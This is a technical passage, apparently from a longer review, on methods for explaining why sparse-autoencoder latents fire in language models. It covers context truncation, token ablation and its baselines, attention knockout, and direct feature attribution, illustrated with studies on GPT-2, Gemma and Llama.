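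Shortening the context was meant to catch labels that are too broad. In earlier work, a unit fired on the "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored well because the scoring method put most weight on recall. Truncation would expose the mistake, since the unit wouldn't fire until the context included "don't" or "can't".

Patterns of this kind worked better for autoencoders with more latents and fewer active at once, and in the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small. They also caught more of the firings in top-k autoencoders, with recall over 1.5 times as high as in ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity. The paper takes this as evidence that top-k latents have fewer spurious firings. If so, some weak ReLU firings may have no short suffix worth finding.

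The paper acknowledges that the method captures only very simple patterns, and that its 64-token contexts may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Such a limit truncates the context before the test begins. If a topic word occurred 100 tokens earlier, it could not affect the recorded activation, and no later analysis of that example would find it. In Cífka and Liutkus's experiments with GPT-J, predictions of most kinds of word stopped improving after 16 to 64 tokens of context, but predictions of proper nouns continued to improve well beyond 162.

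The same paper found that later positions are harder to reconstruct and suggests that they contain more features. If so, shortening the context in a top-k autoencoder removes competing latents as well as evidence, and a latent may stay in the top $k$ even though its pre-activation has fallen. Measuring the latent's margin over its competitors, as well as its activation, shows when this happens.

Researchers still use the method. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that produces one set of latents for each step in a chain of reasoning, such as a mathematical solution. They used Neuron to Graph to look for patterns in the steps that activate each latent, and report clear patterns for a large proportion of the latents. But their encoder is a transformer that reads the whole step and everything before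 it, so a latent fires for a step rather than at a single token. They also aimed to label latents across many examples, not to explain one firing.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

The shortest suffix contains enough evidence to make the latent fire, but the latent may not have needed that evidence in the original text. The search always stops at the nearest sufficient evidence, even if an earlier word contributed more. Suppose the full text about the vet had mentioned a puppy two sentences earlier. The search would still stop at "dog" and never reach "puppy". Yet deleting "dog" from the full text might barely change the activation, because "vet" and "puppy" would keep the latent active.

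Continuing the curve to the beginning of the text may not reveal every earlier duplicate. A duplicate may produce a second jump, as the repeated "idae" did, but it may produce none if the latent has already reached its full strength.

When a latent depends on two tokens together, its activation jumps only when the search restores the one further left. For example, the "board" latent from Kissane and colleagues' two-layer model needs an earlier "chalk" followed by "board". Working leftwards from the final "chalk", the search restores "board" first, which should have no effect because the attention head cannot locate "board" without the "chalk" before it. The latent can fire only once that earlier "chalk" is restored, so the search attributes the whole increase to "chalk", although the head copies its content from "board". The shortest suffix that makes the latent fire still includes both tokens,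 along with everything between them and the target, so it is a good starting point for testing tokens separately.

### Choosing the threshold

The length of the suffix depends on the share of the activation it must recover. In the pets example, the search ends at "dog" if the suffix must recover 50% and at "vet" if it must recover 80%, while requiring 100% keeps the whole sentence. None of these suffixes is the correct one, because each meets a different requirement.

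The same percentage is also a stricter test for strong firings than for weak ones. At 50%, a latent that originally fired at 6 has to recover an activation of 3. With a JumpReLU threshold of 4, it cannot have an activation between 0 and 4, so any firing passes. A latent that fired at 20 has to recover 10, which may need much more text. Suffixes from a latent's strongest examples will therefore tend to be longer than those from its weak ones, even if the cause is the same.

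Pre-activations avoid this problem. A researcher can compute the share $r$ from the token-alone test at every starting point, with $q(s)$ in place of $p_{\text{alone}}$, and report the suffix length for several thresholds on $r$, such as 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%. If all the thresholds lead to the same word, the choice of threshold doesn't matter. If the suffix grows steadily as the threshold rises, the curve has no clear jump and the researcher shouldn't single out one token.

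### Cutting moves the current token

Deleting text on the left gives the current token a lower position number. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the embeddings, so the shift changes the model's input directly. Llama, Gemma and Qwen instead encode the distance between tokens, which deleting text on the left doesn't change, but these models can still compute roughly how far a token is into the text.

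Some latents respond to a token's position in the context. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the two most frequently active latents were always the same in the top-k autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. One was more active later in the context, and the other was more active towards the beginning, though not at the first position. They fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. In a truncation test, the first latent's activation would rise slowly and steadily, just like that of a latent with diffuse evidence, but no earlier word would be responsible.

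The paper's check is to insert a padding token at the beginning and see whether the latent changes. A stronger check is to replace the deleted text with unrelated text of the same length, which keeps the current token in its original position. If the latent recovers, the change in position caused the loss, not the missing words. Several fillers are better than one, because any single filler might happen to contain a trigger.

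### When an ordinary token comes first

Cutting the context also puts an ordinary token in the first position. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first position. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe are part of this mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, the residual vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last one.

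This affects the current token when it comes first in the context. Delisle and Tan found that, at positions with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in their autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. A latent for an ordinary word is unlikely to be active at such a position. It could fail to fire on its own trigger word, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed context.

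The distortion can also affect the restored token. That token is always leftmost, so without a start token it takes the first position, and later layers may not be able to use its content properly. Its effect may then appear only at the next step, when another token takes the first position, and the jump in the curve would be attributed to the wrong token.

Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction in Pythia-160M accounts for 21% of the variance at layer 1, about 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 45% at layer 10, so an autoencoder on a middle layer is most at risk of this problem.

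### Whether to keep the start token

Delisle and Tan also measured the share of variance along the dominant direction with and without a start token. The table gives their results for texts cut to at most 128 tokens. The last column excludes the first position and any special tokens, so it shows how much of the effect is present in ordinary text.

| Model | Start token | All positions | First position and special tokens excluded |
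|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none by default | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | kept | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | removed | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | kept | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | removed | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | none by default | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none by default | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The case for keeping the start token is clear for Llama. Without that token, the dominant direction still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded, so massive activations must also occur on ordinary tokens later in the text.

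Removing the start token is a bad idea, even though Gemma looks cleaner without it. The released Gemma autoencoders exclude the vectors at start tokens, which implies that their training texts contained start tokens. A text without one would put the model in a state that the autoencoder was probably never trained on.

Another experiment by Delisle and Tan shows how much models rely on the first position. In Llama, they replaced the component along the dominant direction with its overall average at every position, and prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used a separate average for each position, the loss stayed at 2.60. The model's predictions depended on the large value at the start, but not on how that value varied from text to text. The start token provides that value in every shortened text.

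The best default is therefore to put the start token before every shortened text and never read the latent at the first position. GPT-2 has no separate start token, but the marker that separated documents in its training data can serve as one.

For Pythia and Qwen, a researcher should avoid the first position and also discard any point on the curve where the current token's residual vector is far longer than is typical. The developers of the Qwen Scope autoencoders removed such vectors from their training data but did not publish their cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers they tested, each cut-off removed the same 0.8% of vectors, or about one per 128-token text. With those vectors included, the early-layer autoencoders reconstructed their inputs worse than a constant average would, so their latents mean very little at such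 positions.

The effect of massive activations also changes with context length. Delisle and Tan tested a released autoencoder for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths. The dominant direction accounted for 88% of the variance in 128-token texts, 67% in 512-token texts and 33% in 2,049-token texts. This would be expected if each text has only a few massive activations, since they would make up a larger share of a short text. For GPT-2, they found almost no difference between 128 and 512 tokens, but those were maximum lengths, and the texts averaged only about 77 and 100 tokens.

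The autoencoder's error outside the dominant direction hardly changed with text length. It was 19% of the variance for the shortest texts and 18% for the longest, so cutting a text to 128 tokens does not seem to make the autoencoder much less accurate on ordinary content. But these figures are averages over all positions. Delisle and Tan did not measure the error separately for the first ten tokens, where the decisive part of a truncation curve often lies.

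## Removing or replacing individual tokens

The shortest suffix that makes a latent fire usually includes words that have no effect on it. In the pets example, the search stopped at "dog and then wrote down the name of", which did not show whether "wrote" or "name" mattered. To find out, a researcher can remove or replace one earlier token, keep the rest of the text in place, and measure the latent again at the target position. Repeating this for every earlier token is called leave-one-out ablation. On the full text, it also tests words that come before the suffix.

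### Scoring a token

Let $a$ be the latent's activation in the original text and $a_{-s}$ its activation after the replacement of token $s$. The token's importance is

$$I_s = 1 - \frac{a_{-s}}{a} .$$

A score of 1 means the latent stops firing, and a score of 0 means the replacement doesn't change its activation. A negative score means the latent fires more strongly without the token. If the activation falls from 8 to 2, the score is 0.75.

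Foote and colleagues used this formula in the first version of Neuron to Graph, with a padding token as the replacement. They treated a token as important if it scored above 0.75, meaning that replacing it removed more than three quarters of the neuron's activation.

The third equation in the later version inverts the ratio, dividing the original activation by the new one. In the example this would give $1 - 8/2 = -3$, and it would be undefined whenever the neuron stopped firing. Foote and colleagues explain in the same passage that a token matters if the activation is much lower without it, so the equation is almost certainly a misprint, and reimplementations should use the earlier form.

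Even the correct formula can exaggerate when a latent has a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, the original pre-activation is 8, and replacing one token lowers it to 3.5. The activation drops to zero, so the token scores 1, as if it were the only cause. A score based on pre-activations is more informative:

$$I_s^{\text{pre}} = \frac{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{-s}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_0} .$$

Here $p_{-s}$ is the pre-activation after the replacement, and $p_0$ is the average for unrelated tokens, as in the token-alone test. With $p_0 = -1$, the token scores $4.5/9$, or 0.5. If the latent doesn't fire in the original text, the first formula divides by zero, but the difference $p_{\text{orig}} - p_{-s}$ still shows whether the token raised or lowered the pre-activation.

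Token scores need not sum to one. The "board" latent fires only when "board" follows an earlier "chalk", so each of those tokens could score 1. Two words that each provide enough evidence could both score close to 0, so a low score means only that the latent can fire without that token in this text. Foote and colleagues scored tokens after shortening each text, which removes many such redundant words. A token can therefore correctly score high in the shortened text and low in the full one.

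### Choosing a replacement

The baseline is whatever takes the removed token's place. Different baselines can give different answers because each changes what the test compares the original text with. The table compares the usual baselines with blocking attention, which leaves the token in place.

| Intervention | What changes | Positions between source and target | Resemblance to training data |
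|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The token disappears and later tokens move forward | Recomputed, one place earlier | Real tokens, but often broken grammar |
| Padding token | The token's identity | Recomputed | Usually poor |
| Zero vector | The token's embedding becomes zero | Recomputed | Poor, since real tokens have non-zero embeddings |
| Average vector | The embedding becomes an average over many tokens | Recomputed | Closer in scale, but still not a real token |
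| Substitute word | One word takes another's place | Recomputed | Good if the word fits |
| Blocked attention from target to source | The target position's attention weights | Unchanged | Normal text, but an abnormal attention pattern |

The first five change the input, so they can alter the vector at every position from the source token onwards. Their effect on the latent therefore includes any influence the source token had through the positions in between. This is useful for measuring the token's total influence, but it doesn't show which route the influence took.

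Deleting a token is simple, but it joins the words on either side, which can introduce an error, as in "The vet examined the and then wrote". A latent might respond to that error. Deletion also shifts the current token's position, though only by one place, whereas a truncation test may shift it by hundreds.

Replacing the source token with a padding token keeps every position fixed, but developers usually hide padding from the model during training, so the model may never have learned what to do with it. GPT-2 has no padding token, and researchers often use its end-of-document marker instead. Because that marker normally separates documents, it could weaken the influence of everything before it. If the software hides the padding token from attention, the test is nearly the same as blocking attention from every later position to the source token.

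Replacing a token's embedding with a zero vector doesn't remove the token's position from the computation. In a model without bias terms, that position gets an attention score of 0 in the first layer. The softmax still assigns it some weight, because only a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero. The position can also collect information from earlier tokens and pass it on in later layers.

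Replacing a token with another word keeps the text natural, but the result depends on which word is chosen. Replacing "dog" with "cat" would probably leave the pets latent active, but replacing it with "table" might switch it off. The first result would show that the latent doesn't depend on "dog" specifically, and the second that it depends on something "table" doesn't provide.

Foote and colleagues obtained substitutes from BERT, a language model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides, and later from DistilBERT, a smaller version. In the later work, they kept a substitute if the neuron retained at least half its activation. This is a good way to find other words that activate a neuron, but it can underestimate a word's importance to a topic latent. If the text before the gap is "The vet examined the", the substitutes will mostly be animals, which fit the same topic. It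 is safer to use several likely substitutes and several unrelated words of the same part of speech, and to report the two groups separately.

### When zero and average baselines disagree

A forum report on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the baseline can matter, though it concerns attention heads rather than tokens. Its author trained a top-k autoencoder with 16,384 latents on layer 12, then looked for latents involved in induction using 2,000 artificial sequences in which two random tokens appeared in order and the first then appeared again. One latent responded strongly to the repetition, and the author replaced the output of each head in the layer to try to find the one responsible.

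| Head | Change in the latent with a zero output | Change with an average output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appeared to drive the latent when the baseline was zero, but no head's removal reduced the latent's activation when the baseline was the average. Replacing head 6's output reduced another latent's activation by about 30% under both baselines, so the two methods don't always disagree.

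The author blames the zero baseline, since head outputs were never exactly zero during training. That is plausible, but the average may be misleading too. It was taken over the same sequences, all of which contained a repeated token, so if head 3 signals repetition, its average output probably retains part of that signal, and the latent could respond to it. An average over sequences without repetition would be a better test. The true effect of head 3 could therefore lie anywhere between the two results.

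The experiment used one model, one layer and one autoencoder size. The author repeated the autoencoder training with two more random seeds and found the same qualitative pattern, but the percentages come from a single run. The author didn't test a third common baseline, the head's output on a different input. Still, the result is a good reason to try at least two baselines before naming a cause.

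An average of token vectors over texts about animals still contains information about animals, so it is a poor baseline for a pets latent. The average should come from texts that don't contain the suspected cause.

### Blocking attention

A researcher can instead leave the text unchanged and stop the target position from attending to the token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this method as attention knockout. The method sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of the chosen layers, so the weight $A_{t,s}$ becomes zero.

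Blocking attention to a token before the softmax makes the remaining weights grow, because they must still sum to one. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes this redistribution in its own use of the method. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 to the start token, 0.3 to "dog" and 0.2 to "vet". Blocking "dog" raises the other two to about 0.71 and 0.29. If "vet" also supports the latent, its larger contribution hides part of the drop in activation. Setting the weight for "dog" to zero after the softmax would leave the others unchanged, but they would then sum to 0.7, which never happens in normal operation.

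The 2023 paper tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, on about 1,200 factual queries each, such as which instrument Elvis Presley played. It blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier tokens, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The method can therefore show in which layers information reaches the last position, as well as which tokens it comes from.

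Information from earlier tokens can collect at an intermediate position. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position pointed to the model's final answer. That share fell to 30.2% when *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* blocked the last position from attending to the whole subject, and to 37.7% when it blocked attention only to the subject's last token. Most of what the last position needed from the subject was thus available at that one token, which can attend to the rest of the subject. For "Elvis Presley", direct attention alone might therefore suggest that "Presley" mattered and "Elvis" didn't.

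But the share also fell to 39.4% when the last position could not attend to itself, so a large drop after a knockout is not enough to show that the blocked token had the relevant content. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) similarly argues that knockouts need controls that block other connections in the same layers, because a knockout changes the computation rather than the input. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* blocks attention from an identity to an item associated with it, then compares the result with blocking attention from an unrelated identity. For a latent, a good control is to block an unrelated source token that originally received about the same attention weight.

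Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a clear case of image information reaching a token by two routes in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The model identified the right panel at the token that named the shape. A set of 16 heads then carried the panel's location to the colon where the answer began, and other heads used it to read the letter from the image. When the researchers blocked those 16 heads at the colon from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases. Blocking 16 random heads from the same layers left 99.8% of answers unchanged. The colon could still attend to the image, but it no longer received the panel's location, which had come from the image through the text.

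Blocking attention from the target to the source tests only the direct route. To cut every route, a researcher must stop all later positions from attending to the source token in every layer up to the autoencoder's. The latent then cannot depend on that token at all. Comparing the two results gives only a rough idea of how much influence passes through other positions, because attention redistributes differently in each case and because, when only a few layers are blocked at a time, the same information can still pass through the others.

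### How far back each layer looks

Replacing tokens at many distances also shows how much context a layer normally uses. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured this in GPT-2 Small, using 600-word passages without punctuation or capital letters. They swapped one word for one of the five alternatives that another language model rated most likely, and recorded how much each unit changed at that word and every later position. The average size of the change at distance $\Delta$, over many passages and swaps, gives the unit's integration window.

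The windows were well described by the sum of a part that fades quickly and a part with a long tail:

$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-\alpha} + (1-c)\,e^{-\beta\Delta} .$$

The first term is a power law and the second is an exponential. The formula scales the effect so that it equals 1 at distance 0. The table gives the median values that Skrill and Norman-Haignere report for units in different layers.

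| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the power law, $c$ | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| Decay of the power law, $\alpha$ | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| Decay of the exponential, $\beta$ | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

Later layers use much more distant text. After one word, the exponential part falls to about 1% of its initial value at layer 2, but only to 50% at layer 6. Nine words back, the power-law part retains about 10% of its initial value at layer 3 and 31% at layer 12. The windows lengthened similarly in LLaMA, a larger model, mostly because the power-law part gained weight. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat apart from a peak at distance 0, so training produces the decline with distance.

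Sentence boundaries also matter more in later layers. In sequences of five 12-word sentences, Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured how much a swapped word's influence dropped across a boundary, after accounting for distance. The median drop rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. They matched the swaps by how far each one moved the embedding, so the drop is unlikely to come from larger changes at some positions than at others.

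Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found a similar boundary effect in the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They kept the last 1 to 20 words of a 100-word text and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. The predictions moved sharply closer to those made with the full text once the intact words extended past the start of the current sentence. The effect was stronger when the earlier words were shuffled or randomly replaced than when they were removed.

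The two studies had different results for punctuation. Liu and Ding found that the boundary effect nearly vanished when they removed the last punctuation mark, but Skrill and Norman-Haignere found one in text with no punctuation at all. One study measured predictions and the other measured internal units. The texts also differed. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's main test joined unrelated sentences, where the change of subject could mark the boundary, and they found a somewhat smaller effect in natural paragraphs. So when researchers study a latent, a full stop can get a high importance score because it changes how the model uses the words around it, even if the latent has nothing to do with full stops.

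These windows are averages over many texts and units, so they cannot identify the cause of one firing. They also treat increases and decreases the same way. But a researcher can measure the same curve for a single latent, using texts in which it fires, and compare the effects of individual tokens with it. A word 200 tokens back deserves a closer look if changing it lowers the pre-activation by 3 when the average effect at that distance is 0.05.

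### Tokens that suppress a latent

If removing a token raises a latent's pre-activation, the token was suppressing that latent. The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues shows that such suppression is common. Its main results come from Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in its family, where adjectives switched off many of a noun's latents. They repeated the test on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Across these models, a single adjective switched off nearly half of the noun's latents in deep layers, and five adjectives typically raised that share by another 20 percentage points. In GPT-2, some of the latents may have switched off because of competition from other latents, since its autoencoders use the top-k rule.

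How latents disappeared was less consistent. The larger Gemma models resembled the smallest, where most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had only fallen below the threshold. In Mistral-7B, almost all of these latents had negative pre-activations, which suggests active suppression, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern. But the Mistral autoencoders have no learned threshold, so Bolik and colleagues counted any pre-activation below −0.1 as negative. How large −0.1 is depends on the scale of the model's vectors, so the cut-off may partly explain the contrast with Gemma.

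The largest loss usually came with the first adjective, so deleting an adjective may give a different result from replacing it. Suppose a latent fires on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". Deleting "yellow" might bring the latent back, while replacing it with "rusty" might not, because the noun would still have an adjective. The replacement test alone would then suggest that "yellow" had no effect, even though its presence had switched the latent off. Together, the two results would suggest that the latent responds to whether the noun has a modifier, not to the colour.

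Bolik and colleagues tested whether latents switch off because of interference between latents whose directions overlap. They added random combinations of latent directions to the noun's vector, without adding any words. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, positive combinations switched off a share of latents comparable to the share lost with real adjectives. But the loss from real adjectives grew with depth, and the loss from random combinations did not follow that pattern. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since autoencoders designed to reduce it lost latents at similar rates.

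To find a suppressor, it is best to start with a text in which the latent unexpectedly fails to fire. The researcher removes each earlier token in turn and looks for a rise in the pre-activation, then inserts the suspected token into other texts where the latent does fire. If the latent stops firing, and unrelated words inserted in the same place don't stop it, the token itself is probably responsible. If any inserted word stops it, the cause is more likely the change in sentence structure or position.

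### The cost of testing every token

Each replacement needs its own run of the model. With 1,024 earlier tokens, testing them one at a time takes 1,024 forward passes, plus one for the original text. Testing every pair takes

$$\binom{1024}{2} = \frac{1024 \times 1023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

passes, and testing every group of three takes more than 178 million. At 100 passes a second, the single tokens would take about ten seconds, the pairs almost an hour and a half, and the groups of three more than 20 days.

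To reduce the work, the model can stop at the autoencoder's layer, which for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is halfway through the network. Replacing a token doesn't change anything before it, so reusing stored results for those positions avoids about half of the remaining computation on average. One run covers every later position, as in the truncation test, and every latent. The whole procedure takes little compute on the short, pruned texts that Neuron to Graph uses. Foote and colleagues processed all 18,432 neurons of their model in about 48 hours on one modest graphics card.

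For longer texts, replacing whole spans first is quicker. The researcher replaces each half of the context separately, divides any half that affects the latent, and repeats this down to single tokens. If one token out of 1,024 is responsible, this takes 20 passes. If three tokens each have a clear effect separately, it takes at most 54. Dividing at sentence or phrase boundaries is better than dividing into exact halves because it keeps related words together.

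A span with no overall effect may still contain tokens that matter. One word might raise the latent's activation while another lowers it by the same amount. Repeating the search with different span boundaries can separate them, and so can starting with 16 or 32 smaller spans instead of two halves. Duplicates in different spans are harder to find, because either can keep the latent active when the other is replaced. Finding them requires replacing several spans together.

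A model given 512 padding tokens in a row may behave differently than it does on any normal text, so unrelated prose of the same length is a better baseline for long spans. Sometimes replacing a whole span has a clear effect, but replacing any one part of it does not. If this holds across several baselines, the researcher should report the span as the cause rather than try to narrow it to a single word.

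## Splitting attention's contribution by source position

Direct feature attribution (DFA) divides a latent's pre-activation among source positions, using the fact that an attention head's output is a sum over those positions. It takes a single run of the model on the unchanged text, whereas testing tokens by replacement takes at least one run per test. Kissane and colleagues developed DFA for autoencoders trained on attention outputs, where the division is exact.

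### Deriving the split

Their autoencoders read each head's output before multiplication by $W_O$. The input joins the vectors from all heads in the layer end to end. At target position $t$, the vector from head $h$ is

$$z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}^h\, v_s^h ,$$

where $v_s^h$ is the value vector, which $W_V$ extracts at position $s$. The encoder row $w_i$ has a matching slice $w_i^h$ for each head, so the pre-activation is

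$$p_i(t) = b_i + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}^h \,(w_i^h \cdot v_s^h) .$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one head and one source position. The projected value, $w_i^h \cdot v_s^h$, is the amount the head would add to the pre-activation if it attended only to position $s$. Summing the terms over positions gives each head's contribution, and summing them over heads gives each position's.

The table gives invented numbers for one head and a pets latent that fires on "of".

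| Source position | Attention weight | Projected value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| vet | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| dog | 0.25 | 24 | 6.0 |
| All others | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 7.8. With a bias of −0.8 and no other heads, the pre-activation is 7. The start token receives most of the attention but slightly lowers the latent's pre-activation, so attention weights alone don't reliably show which tokens made the latent fire.

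Since contributions can be negative, one source can supply more than 100% of an activation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-2 Small latent that fires inside square brackets, using texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The opening brackets contributed about 104% of the activation at the "1"s, 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". By "3" the inner bracket had closed, and the closing bracket contributed negatively. Reporting the contributions themselves is therefore better than reporting percentages alone.

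The terms always add up to the right total, but other ways of dividing it would be equally exact. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the start token, with a projected value of 5, and 0.3 to "dog", with a projected value of 6. The contributions are 3.5 and 1.8. But if the head had given all its attention to the start token, it would have added 5.0 instead of 5.3, so attending to "dog" raised the total by only 0.3. The 1.8 comes from comparing "dog" with a vector that adds nothing, and the 0.3 from comparing it with the start token. Dividing the total therefore involves a choice of baseline, just as removing a token does.

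### Latents that read the residual stream

Many public autoencoders read the residual stream instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived a version of the split for transcoder units, which read the input of an MLP layer. It works for residual-stream latents too, because their encoders also take a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the contribution of position $s$ is

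$$c_{t,s}^{\ell,h} = A_{t,s}^{\ell,h}\; \big(w_i \cdot W_O^{\ell,h} W_V^{\ell,h}\, x_s^{\ell}\big) .$$

The head's output-value matrix, $W_O W_V$, multiplies the source vector. The dot product of the result with the encoder row is the projected value, and multiplying that by the attention weight gives the contribution. Dunefsky and colleagues call this weight a "score", which elsewhere usually means the value before the softmax, but the formula uses the value after it. CircuitLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues used to find the tokens that make a unit fire, relies on the same formula.

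Dunefsky and colleagues treat layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation.

All the terms come from one forward pass. An autoencoder after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has 13 attention layers below it with eight heads each, so a text of 1,024 tokens gives 106,496 terms. The attribution can be spread across many of them. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution in an ordinary model, but only five in a model with additional training to make attention sparse. Summing the terms over heads makes the result easier to read, but it can hide two heads that push the latent in opposite directions from the same position.

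For a residual-stream latent, the split covers only part of the pre-activation. Suppose a pre-activation of 8 is the sum of 1 from the current token's embedding, 4 from attention, 3.5 from MLP layers and −0.5 from the bias. DFA divides the 4 among source positions but does not divide the 3.5, although the MLP layers may have computed it from attention's output. Rescaling the source contributions to add up to 100% hides the missing part, so any list of source tokens should include attention's share of the total.

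Part of the formula doesn't depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues pass the encoder row backwards through a head's output-value matrix, then multiply the result by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This ranks the tokens by how strongly they would activate the unit if that head copied them. If "dog" contributes a lot in a text and also ranks high on this list, the word itself is probably responsible, rather than other information the model had stored at its position.

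### Three latents in a two-layer model

The best evidence that DFA can find a plausible cause comes from three latents in the second layer of a two-layer model. Kissane and colleagues computed the contributions over 10 million tokens and measured what share of the variance came from particular heads and source tokens.

| Latent | Heads | Source tokens | Share over all activations | Share at high activations |
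|---|---|---|---|---|
| "board" comes next by repetition | One head explains 94% | "board" | Over half | Over 99.9% (threshold 5) |
| In a question starting with "Which" | Three heads explain over 10% each | "Which" | Over 50% | Over 95% (above 2) |
| In a text about pets | Mainly one head | Hand-picked words such as "dog" and "pet" | Over half | Over 90% (above 2) |

The source tokens are the ones you would expect from the latents' strongest examples. The "Which" result is useful because no single head accounts for the latent, but most of the heads' combined contribution comes from one word. The pets figure depends on which words the researchers listed.

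These percentages make contributions look more concentrated than they are, because the share of variance is a ratio of sums of squares. If one head always contributes 4 and another always contributes 1, the first explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, but supplies 80% of the total. The distortion is larger when many contributions are small. A "board" token that contributes 5 would explain 99% of the variance alongside 100 other tokens that contribute 0.05 each, even though those 100 also add up to 5. The plain contributions, including the sum of the small ones, are better for explaining a single firing.

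The higher shares also come only from strong firings, so they may not hold for weak ones. Kissane and colleagues found that weak activations were less specific to each latent's apparent meaning. They suggest several reasons, including examples of loose repetition that their automatic check missed and a dictionary too small to give every concept its own latent.

### Testing the "board" explanation

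DFA shows that the "board" latent's input came from earlier "board" tokens, but this result is consistent with more than one explanation of what the latent represents. Kissane and colleagues tried to disprove their explanation using prompts designed to distinguish it from two alternatives.

Measured at every position of a random token sequence and its repeat, the latent fired only where the repetition made "board" the expected next token, so it does not respond to repetition alone. In the sentence about fingernails on "a chalk", the model also expected "board", but the latent fired only when the text contained an earlier "chalkboard". An expectation of "board" is therefore not enough to make it fire.

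They also tested whether the same head produces many latents of this kind. They selected 586 latents for which the head accounted for at least 60% of the decoder weights, measured by adding the lengths of each head's slice, and 500 control latents for which it accounted for less than 10%. For each latent, they found the token whose probability it raised most and drew 200 texts containing that token. A latent of this kind should stay off just before the token's first appearance and fire on the same preceding token when the pair appears again. This happened more than 60% of the time for 450 of the 586 selected latents and 3 of the 500 controls.

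This is strong evidence that the head matters for repetition, although the selection used decoder weights, not DFA, and the test didn't check which source tokens supplied the content. In an earlier stage of the work, described in a forum report, replacing the head's output with its average switched off 443 of the 450 latents.

### Following the contribution further back

Once DFA has identified a source position, the next step is to find out how the relevant content got there. Kissane and colleagues do this with recursive direct feature attribution, which applies the split repeatedly:

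1. Compute DFA for the latent and choose a source position with a large contribution.
2. Use a residual-stream autoencoder to split the vector at that position into latents and an error term.
3. Split each of those latents among the embedding and the earlier attention and MLP layers.
4. Split the attention layers' outputs into latents of their own, choose one, treat the source position as the new target position, and return to step 1.

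Every step holds the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their observed values. This is called frozen attention, and it makes attention's contribution a linear sum of earlier quantities.

The recursion stops at MLP layers. In GPT-2, each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so its output doesn't split into a sum with one part for each input. Two inputs may each be too weak to activate a neuron alone but strong enough together, and there is then no natural way to divide the result between them. The tool that Kissane and colleagues released therefore traces only from one attention layer to another.

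One of their examples uses the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". At the final "'t", the strongest latent in layer 10 receives 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is", the researchers find a latent in layer 2 that fires on the token after "Dave". They conclude that information about Dave reached the final token through "is".

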